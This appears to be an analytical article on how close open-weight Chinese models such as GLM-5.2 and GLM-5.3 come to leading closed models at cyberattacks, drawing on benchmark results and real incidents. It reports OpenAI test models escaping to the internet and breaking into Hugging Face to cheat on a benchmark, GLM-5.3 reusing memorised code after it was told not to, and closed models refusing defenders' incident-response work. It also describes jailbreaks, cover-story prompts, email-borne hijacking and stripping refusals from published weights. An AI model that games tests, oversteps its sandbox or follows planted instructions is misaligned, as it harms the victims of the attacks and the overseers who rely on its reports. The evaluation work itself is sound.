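Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, Axios reported. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release.

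Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its architecture. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws but did not intend such a large improvement in exploiting them. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. Z.ai's claim to have matched Mythos 5 in cybersecurity fits its results on CyberGym but not on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored almost 24 points lower.

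Mythos Preview is a closer match. CAISI had given it 57.2%, about three points more than Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. The two organisations ran their tests separately, but their scores for GLM-5.2 were within three points of each other, so a rough comparison is reasonable.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". It compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the April model, although The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* refers only to "Mythos". The company counted complete exploits instead of flags. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built one in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns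 put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Chance could easily produce a difference of six. On a separate internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. This is much closer than ExploitBench to what made Mythos Preview famous, because nobody had given the model the flaws. But experts were working with it, and one successful session is little evidence of how often it would succeed alone.

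Anthropic benefits if governments and customers see freely available Chinese models as dangerous, so it had a reason to emphasise GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI's own assessment, from 17 September, supports part of Anthropic's case. CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

GLM-5.3 did less well on another CAISI test. The Italian technology site IlSoftware reports that it solved 9.4% of the tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitGym. Mythos Preview had solved 17.5% of that benchmark in May. The conditions may have differed, but if the scores are roughly comparable, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview at exploiting V8 but not yet across the wider range of software that ExploitGym covers.

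The four-month estimate is about the same as GLM-5.2's lag in July. Chinese open-weight models became much better at building exploits over the summer, but American models improved too. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. Z.ai reached that level in about three months, at least on ExploitBench.

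## Tests of long attacks on simulated networks

Tim Hua, an AI safety researcher, publicly offered to bet $100 against $1 that GLM-5.2 would score below both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack step by step. Those odds make sense only for someone at least 99% sure of being right. Hua would have won. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of a 32-step attack. Mythos Preview had completed an average of 22 steps in April.

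### AISI's short tasks

For the July study, AISI tested two open-weight models, V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, on the range and on 70 short tasks. It then compared their results with those of earlier closed models.

Each short task tests a specific skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them:

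| Level | Experience needed | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt. GLM-5.2 tied with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels, and V4-Pro was close to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, which suggests that the lower token limit had not distorted the comparisons.

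A tie with Opus 4.6 puts GLM-5.2 well below Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's spring results on its harder tasks. Mythos Preview solved 68.6% of them, while Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, solved 48.6%. GPT-5.5 may have been slightly better than Mythos Preview, but the difference was within the margin of error.

### The Last Ones

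AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, like someone who has plugged a laptop into a socket in the clinic's waiting room. It must then take control of the whole network. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

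AISI had given Mythos Preview the same test in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of its ten runs. AISI later received a newer version of the model, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives that version's result as six out of ten. In July, UK AISI and CAISI added a score for Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model that they also tested on exploits. These are the results on The Last Ones:

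| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |

AISI's text doesn't give an average for GPT-5.5, but its three complete attacks account for 96 steps. Its average would be as low as GLM-5.2's only if its other seven runs had averaged two steps. Hua's bet was therefore safe for both models.

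It would also have been safe if "Mythos" meant Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes a chart in AISI's July study that shows Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol coming close to completing the range, with GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, so a test that ended there would have shown little difference between them. Overall, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at security even when it was new.

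### Why GLM-5.2 fell further behind on the range

Small differences in skill add up over a chain of dependent steps, and they can produce a gap this wide. If every step has the same chance of success, *p*, and the first failure ends the run, the average number of steps completed is:

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … + *p*³²

For an average of 11 steps, *p* has to be about 92%, and for 22 it has to be nearly 98%. This increase of less than six percentage points at each step doubles how far an attacker gets on average. The formula ignores retries and differences in difficulty, so these percentages are not estimates of either model's skill.

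AISI could not tell why GLM-5.2 stalled. The model may have lacked the skill for a particular step, or it may have had the skill but lost track of its plan over millions of tokens. Better tooling could do more about the second problem, because a harness could keep notes, split up the work and redirect the model when it strayed, as Tencent's did on CyberGym.

AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A slight underestimate would not explain a gap of 11 steps. But AISI did not measure how much a specialist harness would help, so GLM-5.2 might get considerably further with one.

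The token limit may also have affected the models differently. AISI estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, or 46 cents per million tokens, about a third of what Z.ai charges for ordinary input. Most of the 100 million tokens were therefore probably earlier parts of the conversation that the model was processing again, which providers usually bill at a discount. A harness that shortened the conversation would leave more of the budget for new work. However, GLM-5.2 appears to have stopped making progress before it reached the limit, so a larger budget alone might not have helped much.

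Several features of the range make the attack easier than a real one. AISI notes that the network has no active defenders, that it lacks common defensive tools, and that there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the end, which a real network may not have. These advantages applied to all the models, so they can't explain GLM-5.2's lower score, but they make it hard to predict how any of the models would do against a company with a good security team.

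AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few ranges. It says the results on its other ranges were broadly consistent with those on The Last Ones.

### What the attacks cost

GLM-5.2 was cheaper than the closed models it matched, though by less than its list price might suggest. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

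| Model | Full run on the range | Average short task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The costs for short tasks compare the models in pairs, Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro. Each pair's figures cover only the tasks that both models solved every time. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the harder tasks, on which a cheap model might cost a lot and still fail. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual bills may have differed.

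An attacker could buy almost two GLM-5.2 runs for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, but this would be of little use if every run stopped about a third of the way through the network.

V4-Pro is a more extreme case. About 70 runs of it cost as much as one run of Opus 4.5, which is a serious advantage on short tasks, where the two models are about equally good. On the range, V4-Pro did not get as far as Opus 4.5, and extra runs would help only if some got much further than the average.

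### What a lag of four to seven months means

AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. It compared each open model's release date with that of the closed model that performed most like it. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on the short tasks, a lag of four months. On the range, it matched Opus 4.5, released in late November, a lag of just under seven months. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

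The estimated lag of four months is evidence against the headline that China had matched Anthropic. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview ten weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, so if GLM-5.2 had matched it, the lag would have been ten weeks or less. A four-month lag means that GLM-5.2 matched the best models from before Mythos Preview. CAISI, which used different tests, also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

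AISI warns against using the lag to predict that open-weight models will reach Mythos Preview's level four to seven months after April. Its comparison shows how long open-weight developers took to catch up with the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved unusually quickly, and the July results did not show whether open-weight developers could repeat that jump in the same amount of time.

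A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, either. AISI also measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, judged by how long a human expert would take. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, for example, it estimates that Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI calls this a model's time horizon. If the best models' time horizon doubles at a steady rate, a model that is some months behind can handle tasks that are shorter by a factor of:

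2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. A model 8 months behind the leader handles tasks half as long as the leader's at the earlier rate, while a model only 5.5 months behind handles tasks about 44% as long at the later rate. The difference in ability can therefore grow slightly even when the lag falls by almost a third. The two estimates cover overlapping periods, so this is an illustration and not a history of the actual gap.

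The same calculation can't be done for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. AISI's short tasks include six that would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI therefore can't tell how much longer a task would have to be before Mythos Preview started to fail.

### GLM-5.2 in Irregular's scenarios

Irregular, an AI security research company, also found that GLM-5.2 was much better at short tasks than at long attacks. Its report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), describes three sets of challenges that the company gave to its own copy of the model.

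The first set, Atomic Tasks, consists of self-contained technical problems. GLM-5.2 did best on these. It solved three that required exploiting a system in several stages, debugging software at a low level and changing its approach when its first idea failed. Irregular thought the model was technically strong, including at corrupting a program's memory and writing its own exploits.

GLM-5.2 did not complete any of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. It often scouted the network or got through an early stage of the break-in, but then failed to use what it had gained. In some challenges, it got far enough to run its own code on a machine or reach an internal network. At the clinic, this would be like getting into the web server and finding a password there, but never working out which machine it opens.

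GLM-5.2 also failed every challenge in FrontierCyber, where a model has to find a way into real, widely used systems. This failure is less informative because even the best models rarely succeed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports low success rates on FrontierCyber for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest American models of the summer.

Irregular placed GLM-5.2's overall ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found GLM-5.2 less reliable. All three did better than GLM-5.2 on CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.2's individual techniques were about as sophisticated as theirs, so Irregular concluded that its main weakness was in sustaining a long chain of dependent steps. This supports one of AISI's two explanations for the stall at step 11, that the model lost track of the attack, but AISI and Irregular used different networks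 and the causes may differ.

GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 came out before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 trailed both on long attacks, so it is very unlikely to have matched Mythos, although Irregular did not compare it with Mythos directly.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Open-weight models improved quickly after June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a month after GLM-5.2's weights came out. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, one more than Opus 4.6, and finished the attack in one of its ten runs.

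From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had said almost the same about Mythos Preview in April. But Kimi K3 was less reliable. It completed one attack, compared with three for the first version of Mythos Preview and six for the newer one. The leading American models had moved further ahead by then, averaging 28.5 steps.

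Kimi K3's nine failed runs had no consequences on the range, but on a network where defenders read the alerts, they might lock the attacker out after the first failed run.

Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's scenarios, in August, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. About two months later, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13, the most of any open-weight model so far. A scenario counted if the model completed it at least once, so the result is only weak evidence of how often GLM-5.3 would succeed.

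GLM-5.3 succeeded in those three scenarios, where GLM-5.2 had failed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* describes how the model got into an application, used that access to reach internal services and built alternative routes through the network. It then coordinated its work across several machines and repaired its own scripts until it had extracted the target data.

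GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with extra training, so the earlier model's failure to complete attacks was not due to its size or design. The extra training may have improved the model's persistence as well as its hacking. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of general command-line work, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. But Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them deeply or carrying out a complete operation.

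The leading American models were still well ahead. In Irregular's separate assessments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12. The Straits Times notes that the tests of GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra were not identical, but minor differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 23% and 90%.

Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits on ExploitBench almost as often as Mythos Preview did. There is no equivalent evidence that it had caught up at attacking networks, because Mythos Preview has no score on Irregular's scenarios and GLM-5.3 has none on AISI's range.

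### Memorised code in a flaw-finding test

Irregular also tested how well GLM-5.3 could find flaws in source code. The researchers added vulnerabilities to open-source programs and asked the model to find them. They then reviewed some of its successful runs with the help of an AI agent and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of those successes.

Suppose the clinic's website ran on a popular open-source program, and a tester deleted the two lines that check who may see a record. A model that had memorised the original could find the flaw by noticing the missing lines, without having to work out that the page was unsafe. Comparing the code with the original would not help an attacker find an unknown flaw in the same program, because the original would contain that flaw too.

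The 80% figure may include runs in which GLM-5.3 would have succeeded without its memory. Help Net Security reports that the memorised code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion it had already reached. The rules of that test allowed the model to use this code. In another test, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach correct answers.

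Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so the problem affects tests based on public code in general. It may have inflated the scores of both Chinese and American models, and nobody has measured whether it helps one group more. Cutting off a model's internet access does not solve the problem, because the code is already in its parameters.

### DeepSeek and OpenAI in November

By November, the gap looked much smaller in a test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals built two simulated company networks. In one, a model had to break into a network through a public website. In the other, it had to break into one company's network and use it to reach another's. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency that summarised Wired's report on the test, gives the following results for an open-weight DeepSeek model and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved partners:

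| | DeepSeek | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives completed overall | 73% | 81% |
| Objectives completed in the two-company attack | 21 of 31 | 27 of 31 |
| Cost per attempt | $2 to $3 | $17 to $46 |

According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, the overall percentages are averages across the two tests. If both tests counted equally, DeepSeek completed about 78% of the objectives in the simpler attack and OpenAI's model about 75%. All of OpenAI's lead would then come from the two-company attack, where its model completed 87% and DeepSeek 68%. As with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model kept up on the easier test and fell behind on the more complicated one.

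The price difference was larger than in AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. One attempt with OpenAI's model cost as much as five to 23 attempts with DeepSeek.

Vals counted the objectives each model completed along the way, so DeepSeek's 73% is not the share of attempts in which it took over the network. The test covered only two networks. Alex Zenla, co-founder of the security company Edera, thinks open-weight models can already help with advanced attacks, but cautions that American labs may have stronger unreleased systems.

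GPT-6 Sol is several months newer than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model that performs this close to GPT-6 Sol may already have passed Mythos Preview's April level at attacking networks. Testing the same DeepSeek model on The Last Ones would be a good way to find out, because AISI has already published Mythos Preview's results there.

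## Safeguards and observed use by attackers and defenders

The Journal also wrote that hackers would welcome a model they could run without supervision. Some evidence supports this. GLM-5.2 does offensive security work without refusing when nobody mentions a criminal purpose, and hackers were discussing it within about a week of its release. But the detailed investigations that security companies published over the summer don't identify it as the model behind any attack. In its best-documented use in a real incident, a defender, the AI company Hugging Face, used it to investigate a break-in.

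### Safeguards after the weights are published

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, and can also run filters, monitor for suspicious activity and ban accounts. AISI notes that filters, monitoring and bans depend on controlling access to the model. Once the weights are public, no developer can apply these safeguards to every copy.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025, shows how this control can help. Hackers manipulated Claude Code into helping them attack roughly 30 organisations, and a handful of the attacks succeeded, so the safeguards failed at first. But Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing, and over the next ten days it banned their accounts as it found them, warned victims and worked with the authorities. Z.ai could do none of this if the hackers were running GLM-5.2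 on their own machines.

Trained refusals remain when a model is published, because they are part of the weights. But AISI says that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse this training. A developer also can't fix copies already in circulation when someone finds a new way around the refusals. Z.ai acknowledged in August that it would not be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after release, Axios reported.

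Hackers who run GLM-5.2 on their own hardware avoid supervision by a hosting company. But the model's hardware needs would lead many users to use Z.ai or another host, which could keep logs and close accounts.

Defenders who keep their own copy of GLM-5.2 can also rely on it to stay available and unchanged, because nobody can withdraw it. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to Fable 5 overnight on 12 June.

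### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in two ways and got nearly opposite results.

In the first test, the researchers sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with clearly malicious or unauthorised offensive work, such as planning attacks, writing malicious code, carrying out sabotage and avoiding security software. It refused most of them. The researchers then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards. They tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still complied with only a small share of the requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed.

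In the second test, the researchers gave GLM-5.2 ten of the exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. It refused none of them.

The difference probably comes from how the researchers presented the work. A request to steal patients' records from the clinic is openly criminal, while a request to build an exploit for a known browser flaw could come from a criminal, a student or the browser's own security team. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request is not openly malicious. Attackers have no reason to reveal their intent. A stricter model would stop more attackers, but it would also refuse people doing the same work for good reasons, as Hugging Face found in July.

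Other testers' results fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3 in its offensive tests either. Realtid reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 refused plainly harmful requests but complied in 64% of cases when given a misleading cover story. Although GLM-5.3 is the later model, this looks like the same weakness.

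CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact, so the results show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone. A person who altered the weights would get even fewer refusals. CAISI also ran its own copy without extra filters, so Z.ai's hosted service might block more requests.

### Resistance to hijacking

CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2, meaning take control of it while it was working for someone else. For example, a stranger might email the clinic hidden instructions to forward patients' records, and the model sorting the clinic's email might follow them.

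The researchers built a simulated office in which models handled email, calendar events and documents, and they planted malicious instructions in all three. For each combination of model, malicious task and type of file, they chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks against each model. The system needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than against the closed American models. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

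Resistance to hijacking protects the person using the model. This matters to anyone who uses GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, because the attacker may have written some of the files the model reads. The resistance does not stop users from misusing the model, and it might make an attacker's agent harder for defenders to disrupt.

### What security companies saw in June

Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Screenshots from the forums showed that some users had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Others reported that very basic methods were enough to jailbreak it.

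CAISI found that public jailbreaks did little, but it kept the malicious purpose in its requests. At least some of the forum users replaced that purpose with a legitimate-sounding one, which may explain why their results seem to contradict CAISI's. If so, they had found the gap that appeared in CAISI's exploit-building test.

Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that attackers could train GLM-5.2 further for particular targets without any provider seeing it. Roye Bass of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon told Axios that criminals could use it to build their own phishing and fraud tools instead of buying them from other criminals. Both uses are plausible, but neither man described an actual attack that involved either one.

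Baker was cautious about the results. He said that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs found in real use "just aren't that good right now", and that most attackers lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. But before GLM-5.2 came out, Google Threat Intelligence Group had already identified a criminal who planned to use a zero-day exploit against many targets at once. Google believed that the exploit had been developed with AI.

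### Attackers who left their records behind

The best evidence of which models attackers use comes from files that some of them expose by mistake. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found such a case in Zhuhai, China. The hacker's AI agent had started a file server in the wrong folder, which made his tools, passwords and logs public.

According to the logs, the hacker mainly used DeepSeek in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. He had also set up another coding tool to work with several Chinese models, including GLM-5, but used it in only two sessions. GLM-5 predates GLM-5.2, which did not exist when the main recorded attack took place on 7 May.

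In that attack, DeepSeek searched the internet for vulnerable systems, downloaded published exploits and moved on to a different product when the first attempt failed. It did not break into anything, because the systems it found lacked settings that the exploits needed. The hacker did better working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the automated attacks narrowly failed, because systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

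The case partly supports the Journal's point about supervision. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused some of the hacker's requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was his. Unit 42 thinks he probably chose DeepSeek because it was more permissive. But he used DeepSeek through the company's own online service rather than running it himself, so the company could in principle have monitored him.

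Cisco Talos, another security research team, studied a larger set of records that attackers had left on their computers. Most of these attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated methods, often just by claiming to have permission. Hackers who can fool a closed model this easily gain less from an open one.

In one of Talos's cases, though, changing models made a big difference. A Spanish-speaking hacker wanted to attack small applications inside the messaging service Telegram, many of them connected to cryptocurrency. The first model resisted, so he switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. His agent found and exploited real flaws, including IDORs, the kind of flaw Semgrep had used to test GLM-5.2. It copied a database with more than 1,300 users from one application. Talos does not name the uncensored model. It could have been a modified version of GLM-5.2, but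 nothing Talos published suggests that it was.

Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Novices ended up with poor tools they could not improve, while experts built effective systems for breaking into networks. An impressive attack may therefore be better evidence of the attacker's skill than of the model's capability.

Talos could study only attackers who left records behind, and providers can report only what happens on their own services, so both would miss a careful group running GLM-5.2 on private servers. The lack of a confirmed attack with GLM-5.2 is therefore weak evidence that nobody has carried one out.

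### The attack on Taiwan

An attack on Taiwan's government in July shows how a model can be linked to an attack without anyone having identified it. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a campaign from 1 to 4 July in which AI agents started from one government website, mapped 21 connected systems, broke into 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records. The attack later reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies.

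The Israeli security company Dream made the campaign public in August, and Taiwan's government confirmed an attack the next day. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the government's statement did not mention China. Dream found internal messages in the simplified characters used in mainland China, but no other company has published an analysis of the attackers' files.

The attackers built their system from two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Both are harnesses that a user can connect to closed or open models, so the attackers' use of OpenClaw does not show which model their system ran on.

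TechRadar wrote that the attack used "eight open-source AI models", but Tenable describes up to eight agents working in parallel, which could all have been copies of one model. Tenable does not name the model. It lists DeepSeek among the free tools that shaped three similar groups of attacks, but the list also covers the Zhuhai hacker, whose use of DeepSeek is well documented, so DeepSeek may be listed because of him.

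The attackers reportedly had to persuade their model that the operation was an authorised security test. They probably would not have needed to do this if the model's refusals had already been removed, which slightly narrows the possibilities. The model could have been an ordinary copy of GLM-5.2 or one of many other models.

Accounts also differ on how much the agents did alone. Dream described some of their choices as fully autonomous, but according to Ynetnews, Taiwan's digital ministry said the hackers combined manual work with help from AI agents. The methods were mostly familiar. The agents guessed weak passwords and used information the websites exposed about how their login systems worked. Tenable found no single catalogued software flaw behind the campaign. It is alarming that these methods were enough to get into a government network, but that doesn't mean the model could have built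 a difficult exploit.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Many people download open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, from Hugging Face. In July an intruder got into the company's systems by uploading a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack.

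Hugging Face's investigators had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used AI agents to work out the order of events, find which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

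When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know what model was behind the attack. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried it out during a test. The models had gained internet access and broken into Hugging Face to look for answers that would let them cheat on ExploitGym, an exploit-building benchmark. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of releasing model weights, says OpenAI's investigation found that an internal research model with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible. The attack that showed GLM-5.2's value to defenders therefore came from an American company's closed model rather than from a criminal.

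OpenAI's account partly supports Hugging Face's. OpenAI says Hugging Face had already begun its investigation with "their own open-source models" when the two companies made contact, but it does not mention GLM-5.2. The evidence for that model therefore comes from Hugging Face, whose business benefits when open-weight models look useful. Still, Hugging Face had little reason to invent such a specific detail. It chose GLM-5.2 because the closed models refused the work, and it doesn't claim that GLM-5.2 did the work better than a closed model would have.

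Another advantage of keeping the work in-house was that the logs, which included references to stolen credentials, did not have to leave Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since admitted the company to its trusted-access programme for defenders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That may prevent refusals in a future emergency, but using OpenAI's hosted models would still mean sending the evidence to OpenAI.

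Hugging Face published no error rate for GLM-5.2, but a separate test suggests where it might go wrong. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on turning evidence about attacks into information that defenders can share. GLM-5.2 did as well as the other two at linking attackers' behaviour to known techniques and at removing sensitive details from reports. It was much weaker at picking out indicators, the traces that can help defenders recognise the same attacker elsewhere. Its precision was 0.51, so an analyst would have to discard about half the indicators it picked out. It also made the most unsupported claims about how pieces of evidence were connected.

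Hugging Face's investigation also involved extracting indicators. If GLM-5.2 made mistakes at a similar rate there, the staff would have had a lot to check, though they might still have saved days. The full set of tests cost about $75 with GLM-5.2, $84 with GPT-5.5 and $207 with Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 was only slightly cheaper than GPT-5.5, so for many defenders privacy would be the stronger reason to choose it.

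### Comparing GLM-5.2 with Mythos from real incidents

A successful break-in shows that a particular combination of people, models and tools could get into a particular network. It doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether a weaker model would have done just as well. For example, many models might have been able to get into the Taiwanese accounts with weak passwords.

Real incidents are an even poorer guide to what Mythos can do, because Anthropic decides who can use it. Criminals can download GLM-5.2, but to use Mythos 5 they would have to steal or misuse an approved organisation's access. If attackers eventually use GLM-5.2 in many more attacks than Mythos, the most likely reason will be that it was easier to get.

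*Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that measuring GLM-5.2's contribution in the Hugging Face case would require matched incident-response trials, in which teams handle comparable incidents with and without the model. A comparison with Mythos would need other teams using Mythos on the same incidents. Even then, the trials would measure skill at investigating attacks, which is different from skill at finding or exploiting flaws.

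In August Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, Axios reported. This count is the field evidence closest to Anthropic's original case for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had spoken of thousands of flaws in April. The totals look similar, but Z.ai's combines several models without a separate figure for GLM-5.2. The two companies also searched different software, with unknown amounts of computing and human help. Fort's scan of FreeBSD suggests that a company might reach a similar total with a much weaker model if it scanned enough code.

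## What the report was taken to show about restricting Mythos

ZeroHedge took the Journal's story as evidence that American restrictions were driving people to Chinese models and hobbling American AI. Much of that argument would work even if GLM-5.2 were clearly worse than Mythos. Written out in full, it makes these claims:

| Claim | Does GLM-5.2 have to match Mythos? |
|---|---|
| Washington restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because attackers could misuse them | No |
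| Attackers can already get the same abilities from GLM-5.2, so the restrictions protect nobody | Yes, including at building exploits |
| Attackers will get the same abilities soon, so the restrictions only buy time | No, a narrowing gap is enough |
| Customers who lose American models turn to Chinese ones | No, GLM-5.2 only has to be good enough for their work |
| American companies lose money and users, and their lead shrinks | No, but many customers have to leave and stay away |

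The restrictions offer some protection, contrary to the claim that they protect nobody. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits, so a criminal who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June did not get the capability Anthropic was withholding.

The effect on customers also depends on which restriction is meant. Anthropic had never sold Mythos to the public, so keeping it private could not drive ordinary customers away. The government's June order took Fable 5 from people who had just started using it, and that could make them leave.

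### Why customers turned to GLM-5.2

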